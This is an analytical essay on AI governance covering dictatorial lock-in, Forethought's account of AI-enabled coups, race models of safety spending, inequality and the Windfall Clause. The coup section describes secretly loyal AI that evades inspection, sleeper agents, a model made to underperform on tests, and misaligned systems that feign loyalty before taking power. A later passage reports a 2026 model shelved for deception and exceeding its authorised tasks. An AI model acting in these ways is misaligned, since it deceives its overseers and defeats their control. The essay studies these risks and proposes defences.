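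The argument relies most heavily on alignment when it comes to succession. Dictators have long tried to avoid leaving power to somebody else. Nursultan Nazarbayev, the former ruler of Kazakhstan, spent millions of the state's money on research into longer life, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink called Nar. An AI successor is an improvement on an heir only if it has the dictator's goals. If it is misaligned, the dictator's project ends anyway, and everyone else might die too. Solving alignment would therefore give dictators a successor they could rely on to continue their project, which no previous dictatorship has had.

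Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the most ambitious version of this case in *AGI and Lock-in*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly everything people can do. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions of years and plausibly trillions. They say the causes of instability in past institutions include foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social changes that favour new values. Even if AGI made such lasting institutions feasible, it wouldn't follow that anyone would build them.

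The argument about external competition seems weaker than the others, because it requires one state to get far ahead of the others and use its lead before they catch up. But a regime with nuclear weapons may only need to deter its rivals. 80,000 Hours also describes a case in which a totalitarian government entrenches itself in one large country, using technology it has bought, copied or stolen. That would condemn a large share of humanity to indefinite oppression without a world empire. Democracies might also build a strong world government to manage dangerous technology, only for a totalitarian group to capture it later. The remedies Bostrom considers for a vulnerable world could make such a capture possible.

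80,000 Hours roughly estimates the risk over the next century at about 0.3 percent. It multiplies a 25 percent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 percent chance that someone then tries it, and a 5 percent chance that they succeed. All three inputs are guesses, but the calculation helps locate disagreements. Somebody certain of both the technology and the attempt would still put the risk at only 5 percent. Changing the chance of success could raise the estimate the most, and 80,000 Hours set it low partly because it expected the rest of the world to resist.

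The economist Bryan Caplan, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate depends heavily on the number of independent countries, dropping to 0.1 percent if that number does not fall and rising to 25 percent if it falls to one.

People outside the regime would also need time to respond. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will begin within ten years. If one does, many of the new ways to make a regime last would arrive close together, before citizens and rival states had worked out how to counter any of them. It is much less clear what would happen if several long-lived AI institutions with conflicting values appeared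 at once. They might hold one another in check, or divide the world and each lock in its own part.

The lack of precedents for entrenchment is good evidence that it is hard for rulers who must rely on other people. It is weaker evidence about rulers who don't need other people, because no such ruler has ever existed.

### Coups in established democracies

Dafoe's agenda dealt mostly with governments tightening their control over a population. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could take over a government, even in a stable democracy. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, well beyond what existed when it was published. The work comes from much the same circle as the earlier arguments. Finnveden helped write *AGI and Lock-in*,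 and Dafoe thanked Hadshar in the 2018 agenda.

Forethought names three developments that would make coups easier. In the first, institutions replace their staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, officials rush to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. Engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies what they should do when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders.

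The second development is secret loyalty, in which a system appears to serve the public while working for somebody else. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most of its researchers with obedient AI systems. The executive tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and each generation does the same to the next. The company then sells a descendant to the army. The army may inspect it carefully but miss the tampering, because it happened years earlier and the system can put great effort into passing the inspection.

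The third is exclusive access. Rising costs, AI that speeds up AI research, or a government decision to centralise development could leave one project far ahead of the others. Security rules within that project might restrict the strongest models to its leaders. A few individuals could then have better strategic advice and hackers than the rest of the country combined.

Forethought describes four ways of using these advantages to seize power with military AI. A leader could give orders through a badly designed chain of command. Someone to whom the AI is secretly loyal could activate that loyalty. Somebody with superior hacking ability could take over machines that the army already uses. The head of a company with a large robot workforce could rapidly build a private army without human workers who might report it. The plotters might not need most of the armed forces, since coups have succeeded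 with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

AI would also make older ways of concentrating power easier. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let a president enforce every rule against opponents while overlooking the same offences by friends. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies might also worry less about keeping its citizens prosperous. Coups often succeed by looking inevitable, and if most officers relied on the same AI adviser, a plotter who controlled it could have it tell them all at once that the coup had already won.

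The most important addition to the 2018–2020 account is the suspicion that the developer's own leaders might seize power. Dafoe expected power to move towards corporations as well as governments, but he discussed repression by states and dictators. Constitution design then relied on the developer to set up fair control over a superintelligence. *AI-Enabled Coups* counts the person who would do this among the most likely plotters. An executive can reach a system before any government has seen it, and may be able to order it to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

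The two accounts also differ on timing. Dafoe thought that questions about domestic politics were generally less relevant if AGI arrived within ten years. Forethought considers it plausible that AI will surpass human experts within five or ten years, so it regards preventing a coup as urgent. Slow changes in public opinion and forms of government matter less if AGI comes quickly, but a coup remains a risk even then because it can happen in a day.

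Forethought argues that a plotter could use AI to stage a coup whether or not researchers solve alignment. If they don't solve it, the systems may only pretend to be loyal, and the coup might succeed for a while before the systems took power for themselves. A plotter with aligned systems would keep power. Visibly misaligned systems are the least useful for a coup, so progress on alignment removes one practical obstacle to it, although it also makes an AI takeover less likely.

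Forethought attaches no overall probability to these scenarios, and some parts of them have more support than others. Researchers have built small demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. But Forethought accepted that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the work needed too many people. Hacking ability has advanced quickly since then, but the British tests that showed this in 2026 involved breaking into an undefended simulated network, which is much easier than defeating an army on alert.

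Events in 2026 are also evidence against one company quickly gaining exclusive access to a powerful AI capability. Within weeks of Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI had a model about as good at hacking. However, a rival's progress does not stop a few people inside one company from keeping its best model to themselves.

### Machines that refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* first proposes rules for what AI systems may do. They should follow the law, refuse to insert secret loyalties into other systems, and avoid serving a party's interests when they work for the government. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a domestic uprising. This would preserve the protection that Dafoe feared would be lost.

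Requiring robot soldiers to refuse illegal orders limits intent alignment, because a soldier that refuses an order is not trying to do what its commander wants. Armies may resist building such machines, because today's military AI follows instructions and leaves the human operator to judge what is legal. The law can also be unclear in a constitutional crisis, when each side claims to be acting lawfully. A leader with a clever AI lawyer might then persuade the machines that a coup was legal.

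Companies would then need technical ways to enforce the rules, including against their own executives. Independent auditors could look for signs of hidden loyalties in a model, its training data and the code that produced it. Different teams could control different stages of development, so that no one person could tamper with all of them. A developer could also store a digital fingerprint of a finished model in several places, which would reveal whether anyone had altered the model later. Armies could buy from several suppliers whose systems do not all come from the same AI project.

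A leader who wants to seize power may first remove the safeguards, but Forethought gives several reasons why the safeguards could still help. A government cannot change its contract with an AI company on its own, and other powerful people would notice if the company stopped sharing information. Many potential plotters are probably opportunists who would never form a plan unless they already had the means. People who don't yet know who will be able to take power also have a reason to agree now that nobody should, though this reason gets weaker as it becomes clearer who is winning.

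Access is the hardest problem, because keeping a dangerous model away from the public leaves it with a few executives. Forethought proposes sharing the most dangerous abilities with auditors, government bodies and legislators from all the main parties, and having several of these groups monitor their use. Each extra group reduces the risk of a coup but slightly increases the risk of a leak.

A government could also put all advanced AI development into one national project. The project might protect the technology better from foreign spies and, with no domestic competitors, spend more on safety. But nobody outside it would know enough to inspect its work, and the whole army might come to depend on a single supplier. Forethought therefore advises against centralising unless other risks make it necessary, even though separate projects have more reason to race one another.

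## Would developers still race if they knew how to align AI?

A company that knows how to align its AI may still skip part of the work if a rival is close behind. Each developer decides how much of a known alignment method to use and how long to test its AI before release.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expressed this worry as a small mathematical model. Later writers drew on the paper. Dafoe's agenda, for example, cites it for the claim that racing makes misaligned AI much more likely.

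Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets 0.

A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1. If a rival wins without a disaster, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and minds a rival's success as much as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

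Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can still win by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It would then get about s − D, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, or more simply, s ≤ D/e.

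The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. The follower could still win by cutting its safety to 0.3, but its expected payoff is the same if the leader wins (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

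In this version of the model, the stronger team always wins, and the danger comes from the safety it gives up to stay ahead. Extra competitors increase the danger because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

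These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure a real company's capability or enmity on the model's scale. The model also assumes that one team wins everything and that a disaster hurts all teams equally. In the baseline model of *To regulate or not* (2019), following safety procedures takes extra resources and slows developers down, but the risk from skipping the procedures falls only on the developer who skips them. This gives a careless company more reason to slow down than if everybody shared the damage.

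### What cheap alignment would change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team loses one unit of capability for each unit of safety. Better alignment research could reduce that loss. As an illustration that goes beyond their paper, suppose a team's score is c − ks, where k is the capability lost per unit of safety and represents the alignment tax. The follower must now give up D/k of its safety to overtake, so the leader chooses s = D/(ke), again up to a maximum of 1.

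For two teams with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is then:

| Cost of safety (k) | Lead of 0.02 | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 99% | 95% | 85% |

Developers cut far fewer corners when alignment puts them at only a small disadvantage. Reducing k from 1 to 0.1 lowers the average chance of disaster in the two-team race from 67 percent to about 10 percent. The remaining risk comes from races between nearly equal teams, where even a small disadvantage can decide who wins.

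The original model gives the same result if capabilities vary more widely, because dividing k by ten is equivalent to multiplying every team's capability by ten. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, notes that when capabilities vary more widely between firms, the firms will probably sacrifice a smaller proportion of their score to reach a given level of safety.

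The exception for near equals depends on the teams knowing almost exactly how they compare. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and k is 0.1, as many as ten hostile teams will all choose full safety. Skipping precautions would only slightly improve a team's chance of winning, but it would make a win much riskier. Real developers know more than that about one another, but not enough to be sure that a lead is only 0.02.

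Dafoe calls the relation between what developers put in and how safe their systems become the "safety production function". The inputs he lists include money, computing power, talent, time for evaluation, limits on a system's speed or generality, and a culture in which people report risks. His easy case, where safety costs 1 to 10 percent as much as developing the system, corresponds loosely to a k of 0.1 or less. His middle case corresponds to values between 0.1 and 1, and his hard case to values above 1.

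The match is loose because Dafoe's percentages measure cost, while k measures lost capability. A company that can easily raise money may pay 10 percent more without losing any time. But a two-month test that cannot begin until the system exists delays the release by two months, however rich the company is. Two alignment methods with the same price could therefore affect a race very differently, and methods that developers can apply early, or alongside other work, are especially valuable.

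A government might try to lower the cost of safety by making computing power cheaper. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that this can work if doing more safety research improves safety faster than doing less performance research does. It can also work if the government gives one developer a subsidy large enough to deter the others from risky competition. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often do harm. In the race model, teams take the greatest risks when they are nearly level, so modest help might do harm by bringing a careful second-place team close to the leader.

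Easy alignment might also encourage racing. A developer has much more to gain from winning if it trusts its alignment method than if it expects its AI to cause a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a survey of recent race models, describes a similar result by Fudenberg and Koh, in which low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. So progress on alignment may remove a reason to stop racing, even if it makes each step of the race less dangerous.

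### Secrecy and the number of rivals

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities increases the danger. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, both choose full safety. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If each knows both capabilities, the chance is 42 percent, because the leader cuts its safety whenever the other team is close. When enmity is low, knowing only their own capabilities can be more dangerous for the teams than knowing both, but knowing neither is always safest.

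Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about secrecy in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where they find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. The two results are compatible. Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react to one another, so they can use information only to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. In a race that lasts for years, a firm can slow down on condition that its rival does too, but it then needs to see whether the rival has done so. Real AI development looks more like the long race, so secrecy is probably a poor remedy for racing.

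*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also studies a continuing race, in which two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to maximum speed. Safety improves over time, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the safe level. The firms can settle into pausing when both are slightly beyond that level and racing once they are far beyond it. But they can also settle into constant racing, each because the other does. In one version of the model, constant racing remains possible even if safety improves almost as fast as the firms can advance. Rapid progress in alignment research would therefore not guarantee an end to the race, although the model does not show which pattern real firms would follow.

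UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, and a smaller share to safety, as more firms enter. Firms may even keep racing when they expect the technology to do them more harm than good.

A firm may race to build an AI that it would not build if it had no rivals. Suppose the winner gains 10 if all goes well, every firm loses 40 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 30 percent. A firm with no rivals would expect to lose 5 by building the AI (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40), so it would not build it. If a rival is going to build it anyway, the firm would expect to lose 12 by staying out. Joining the race with an even chance of winning would reduce the expected loss to 8.5, provided that joining does not add to the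 risk.

This may explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and call for regulation while continuing to invest billions. Their warnings could be sincere, since a rule that binds every company would relieve the pressure on each to race, but one cannot tell from the model whether they are.

Merging the competitors would usually make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues recommend it, along with building trust, sharing technology and favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. But having only one or two developers would leave the world more vulnerable to the seizures of power that Forethought fears. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that restricting computing power does not always help, because in a market with few firms, extra resources may let developers spend more on safety as well as on new capabilities.

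### Do customers pay for safety?

Competition often makes ordinary products safer. Parents will pay more for a safe pushchair, and car makers advertise their crash-test results. On this view, competition leads to too little safety mainly when a product endangers people who neither make nor buy it. If customers wanted an aligned AI, a company would have good reason to align its own.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield accept much of this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). All three worked at OpenAI, so they were writing about incentives that their own employer faced. They ask why drug companies, which also gain from being first, don't constantly cut corners on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers force drug companies to bear more of the cost of their failures.

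Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and even the developer may not understand why it behaves as it does. Many harms fall on people other than the buyer. People accused of crimes, for example, suffer more from a biased risk-assessment tool than the courts that buy it. A large enough disaster could also cost more than the company can pay, so it has less reason to worry about the worst outcomes. Regulators could correct some of this, but they would need detailed technical knowledge, and a company may be able to move to a country with looser rules.

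Dafoe answers the point about customers differently. He uses "safety" to mean only the precautions that do not also help a developer win. Competition will supply whatever precautions customers reward, but developers will still be tempted to cut the rest. This can happen even when the danger falls on the developer itself, because accepting more danger to keep up can be rational. Dafoe compares this to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only one gets the prize. He measures competitive pressure by how much extra effort improves the chance of winning, which is very little for a developer far ahead or far behind and a lot for one in a close contest.

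The reply leaves open how much of alignment customers reward. It may be a large part, since an AI that ignores instructions or lies about its work is a bad product. Customers will notice everyday disobedience and switch to a competitor. They are much less likely to notice that a system that has behaved well for a year would do something disastrous in an unusual situation. Market pressure therefore gives developers good reason to fix common failures, but much less reason to spend months looking for rare ones.

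The Uber crash of 2018, in which engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake, shows that a company can have a safety technology and not use it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that better engineering would not have been enough, because the engineers were responding to market and career pressures. Within a country, legislatures and courts can change those pressures by making rules that bind every company.

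No comparable authority exists over countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, on weapons that act without human approval. Work knew that such weapons could cause accidents, but thought the United States might still adopt them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". Even a country that would prefer to be careful might then feel compelled to take the risk.

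### How competitors could cooperate

Askell and colleagues treat responsible development as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each has a reason to be careless. In their account, companies cooperate if they all keep up an acceptable level of safety work, even if they compete on everything else.

Whether a company cooperates depends on its payoffs and on how much it trusts its rival. Suppose, for illustration, that each company gets 8 if both are careful and 3 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 10. Carelessness is the better choice whatever the rival does. If a regulator fines careless companies 2.5, being careful becomes the better choice for any company that thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be careful too. With a fine above 3, being careful is better even for a company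 that doesn't trust its rival at all.

A fine makes carelessness less profitable, and other changes could also help. Companies could gain more from being careful together, for instance through joint research. Insurance or subsidies could reduce what a careful company loses when its rival cheats. Companies could build trust by letting outsiders inspect their work. Askell and colleagues add that mistaken beliefs may be part of the problem, as when companies overestimate how far their interests conflict, and that correcting those beliefs would probably help.

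Other industries have tried to regulate themselves, with mixed success. American nuclear plants have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects them and spreads good practice. The chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care. Researchers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, and Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can punish offenders. Voluntary cooperation among AI companies may need similar backing.

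The analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it often does not. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that late entrants usually do better than the first. The race may also have no end, in which case companies would keep competing to stay ahead and would have many chances to build trust and to retaliate against cheats.

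*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs. Supporters of racing assume that a country or company does best by racing whatever its opponent does, as a careless company does without the fine. The paper argues that these supporters overestimate the prize and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, leaders who understood their own interests would slow down without any fine. But the argument relies partly on the dangers of moving fast, including misalignment, so it would have less force if alignment were cheap and reliable.

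### Promises and the language of a race

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If competitors kept such a promise, it would help, because a company willing to assist its rival has very little enmity towards it and because the assistance would turn two teams into one. But OpenAI itself would judge which projects were safety-conscious and which were close to success. The Charter also stated that OpenAI had to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough on their own. OpenAI therefore planned to race at the front and give way at the end, when it would have the most to lose by doing so.

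The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer mention stepping aside for another project, according to index.vn's *openai updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. Rivals would therefore have been unwise to rely on OpenAI's earlier promise to do so.

The way leaders talk about a race can also make it worse. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about the growing use of race language. They accepted that it reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI. But they thought both the language and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could increase the risk of conflict. They wanted researchers to look for alternative descriptions of AI development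 that would encourage cooperation.

The race model shows how language could have this effect. Persuading each side that the other's victory would be a catastrophe raises e, and in the earlier example, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increased the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 percent. But that belief may be correct. A country that expects its rival to use AI for conquest or robust totalitarianism has good reason to fear losing, and urging calm will not remove that reason.

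American officials now use this language openly. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the government's AI Action Plan makes dominance in a global race its primary goal. Vice President Vance has suggested that if the United States pauses to work on safety, Americans could be "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His remark concerned military systems, where misalignment could be especially dangerous.

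Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how AI companies encouraged this way of thinking by promoting the race with China in newspaper advertisements, policy papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the race in an essay against AI safety regulation. The article draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support for his earlier warning. But it suggests that some of the people who describe the race benefit when governments believe in it.

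### What developers did in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the decision to poor results in alignment tests. The model was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. OpenAI was competing closely with other companies when it gave up the release.

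OpenAI's delay is good evidence against the view that competition always defeats safety, but weaker evidence about how much a company would sacrifice for safety. A model that deceives its users is a bad product, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to hold it back. The delay was also short, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. No leading developer is yet known to have accepted a delay of a year or more, which Dafoe's middle and hard cases might require.

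Delays may also be setting developers back more than they used to. The independent evaluator METR, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. At that speed, a developer that delays two months for testing loses as much progress as it would have lost in four months at the earlier rate.

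This does not necessarily make the race more dangerous. If every developer speeds up equally and leads stay the same length in months, the leader's advantage grows along with what it loses by delaying. In the illustration with k, both D and k double, and the leader chooses the same level of safety as before. If only one developer speeds up, its lead grows and it can be more careful. The danger increases when rivals speed up and remain nearly level, because each month of caution then sets a developer back further, and nobody has a larger lead to make up for it.

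Faster progress also makes cooperation harder. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable precaution in a race, but it makes it harder for rivals and governments to check what the company is doing. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that very rapid development might leave companies with effectively one decision about whether to cooperate, and no later chance to reward a rival that kept its word.

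## Who would get the gains?

A developer that wins the race without a disaster still owns its AI. If the AI is aligned with its owner, it will make money for the owner, and intent alignment doesn't require the owner to share the money. Solving alignment could even make inequality grow faster, because a company can replace its employees with AI only once it trusts the AI to do their work.

### Why aligned AI might widen inequality

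Economists divide income into a labour share, which people earn by working, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of companies, machines and land. Capital is more unequally distributed than the ability to earn a wage, so inequality tends to rise when the labour share falls. Dafoe observed in 2018 that the labour share was already falling. He expected AI to push it down further and human-level AI to make it ever smaller.

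In an economy where everyone earns the same wage but the richest tenth of the population own all the capital, the other nine-tenths receive 54 percent of total income when wages make up 60 percent of it. If wages fall to 20 percent of income, their share falls to 18 percent. If the economy tripled in size meanwhile, they would be no poorer than before, but the owners' income from capital would be six times as large.

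The labour share does not have to fall. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) notes that the outcome depends on how easily firms can substitute automated work for human work. If the two mostly complement each other, as when a program reads scans and a doctor treats the patients, more automation raises wages. If a firm can use one instead of the other, the labour share falls. AI that could do almost any job would be a close substitute for most workers, so as AI improves, it becomes harder to argue that the labour share will not fall.

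Digital markets add to the problem by favouring a few firms. Writing a program costs a lot and copying it costs almost nothing, so the best product can serve the whole market. A firm with better AI also attracts more customers, whose data help it improve the AI further. Dafoe gave Google, Facebook and Amazon as examples of the resulting near-monopolies. AI could spread this pattern to many services that people now have to provide in person.

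Several companies with similar models might compete on price, and much of the gain would then go to their customers. But many of those customers are themselves companies, and a company that replaces its staff with cheap AI may pass the savings to its shareholders. Strong competition between AI developers therefore limits how much they can earn, but it doesn't protect wages.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), which Dafoe drew on, Korinek and Stiglitz distinguish two effects of innovation on income. Innovators earn more than their innovation cost them, because rivals cannot copy it at once. Innovation also changes what employers will pay for different kinds of work, so people who had no part in it can lose income. Antitrust policy and shorter patents can reduce the innovators' surplus, but workers whose wages have collapsed need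 some other source of income.

Korinek and Stiglitz defend redistribution by comparing it to insurance. If people could have insured themselves before they knew whether they would be innovators or workers, the innovators would now be compensating the workers. Nobody sells such insurance, partly because it is hard to write a contract about a machine that has not yet been invented. Taxes and transfers can therefore bring an economy closer to what a perfect market would have produced. This is a good reply to people who oppose redistribution because it interferes with the market, but not to people who think innovators have a right to whatever they earn.

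In one of Korinek and Stiglitz's models, machines become perfect substitutes for workers. In the long run, the gains go to the owners of resources that people cannot make more of, perhaps land or minerals. Because the supply of these resources is fixed, a government can tax their owners without reducing production and use the money to make everybody better off. Compensation is therefore easy in theory, but Korinek and Stiglitz leave aside the politics of getting a government to pay it.

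The politics are harder still between countries. Poor countries have often grown by offering cheap labour, and automation may take away that advantage before they become rich. AI companies may also leave countries that tax them heavily. Dafoe feared that countries would compete to offer the lowest taxes and the weakest welfare systems. He asked whether they could agree on a global tax system instead, or whether AI companies were too tied to particular places to leave.

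### What the winners would owe

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) try to address fair shares without choosing a theory of justice. They take people's existing disagreement about how much equality matters as given, and ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change each person's view. They propose three principles for dividing the gains.

The first principle, universal benefit, is that everyone alive when superintelligence arrives should get some share of the gains. The paper's example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence might kill everyone, its developers expose her to that risk without asking her, so fairness requires that she also benefit if things go well. This argument gets weaker as alignment improves, because there is less risk to compensate her for, but it keeps some force as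 long as war or misuse could still harm her.

The second principle, continuity, is that the change should be orderly and should not concentrate or reshuffle wealth and power more than necessary. Wealth and power are concentrated when fewer people hold more of them, and reshuffled when people change places, as when a lucky start-up displaces an established firm. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who want to help the poor usually want less inequality, and that having a few of the poor swap places with the rich would do little to achieve this.

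The third principle, "epsilon-magnanimity", is named after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. Under this principle, somebody should make sure a goal is met if it has some support, meets little objection apart from its cost, and would take only a tiny fraction of total resources. An extremely rich state that gave 0.1 percent of its income to the rest of the world might end poverty everywhere. Whether it gave 0.1 percent or 10 percent would then matter much less than whether it gave anything.

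To show how cheap generosity could become, Bostrom and colleagues imagine spending 5 percent of world output on an income of $40,000 a year for every person. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, this would cost about $304 trillion a year. World output would have to be about $6,000 trillion, which is 75 times the 2017 figure of $81 trillion, or about 50 times after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. That growth requires roughly six doublings, which would take about two centuries at the past century's rate, when output per person doubled about every 35 years. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, has argued that human-level machine intelligence could make the economy double every year or even every month.

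Sharing would be cheap only at the end of this growth. If world output were ten times its 2017 level, the same income would still cost about 38 percent of that output at market exchange rates. Many people might have lost their wages by then, so they would need help when helping them was most expensive.

The argument also assumes that the winners care at least a little about other people. Rich countries today could do a lot of good abroad with a small part of their income, but they often do less than they could. The winners may also value wealth for the advantage it gives them over others, including political power, and they cannot share that advantage without losing some of it.

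Bostrom and colleagues' second argument for sharing appeals to self-interest. Nobody knows yet who will build superintelligence. An extra dollar is worth less to a billionaire than to a poor person, so most people should prefer a guaranteed share to a small chance of owning everything. They reason similarly about power, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives. It is therefore easiest to get people to promise to share while nobody knows who will build it.

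### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which an AI firm would promise now to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous. Signing would be voluntary, but the promise would be legally binding. O'Keefe and colleagues, including Dafoe and Garfinkel, published the proposal in 2020 with funding from OpenAI and others. They thought such profits unlikely but not implausible, and said they were not very confident that anyone should adopt the clause.

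The clause measures a firm's annual profit, before income tax, as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It doesn't use a fixed dollar amount because a sum that looked huge when the firm signed might look ordinary after decades of rapid growth. O'Keefe and colleagues treat a profit of 1 percent of gross world product as a windfall, and they found no firm in history that had earned that much. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of gross world product.

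Their illustrative rates work like tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit within its band. They give the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in this band | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
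| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The firm would donate about $488 billion, or just under 10 percent of its profit. The brackets raise the total gradually, so the firm always keeps part of any extra dollar it earns and has no reason to stop just below a threshold. The small early payments in the 1 percent band would get the firm used to paying, give the recipients time to organise, and make it harder for the firm to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

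A donation of $488 billion could pay for a great deal of medicine, but divided equally among 10 billion people it comes to about $49 each. The illustrative clause could reduce poverty, but it couldn't replace people's wages if work disappeared. It also falls far short of the generosity Bostrom and colleagues imagine. At these rates, a single firm would have to earn about 16 percent of gross world product before it owed 5 percent of gross world product.

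### Would it be lawful, and why would a firm sign?

Company directors have to act in the interests of their company, and it is not obvious that giving away half a trillion dollars would do so. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there usually defer to directors' business judgment, but they require donations to be reasonable. As a guide, they have used the federal limit on deductible corporate gifts, which was 10 percent of taxable income. In the one Delaware case on this question, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the parties disagreed about whether a gift to a museum came to 7 percent of net income or more than 15 percent, and the court let the gift stand without deciding which figure was right.

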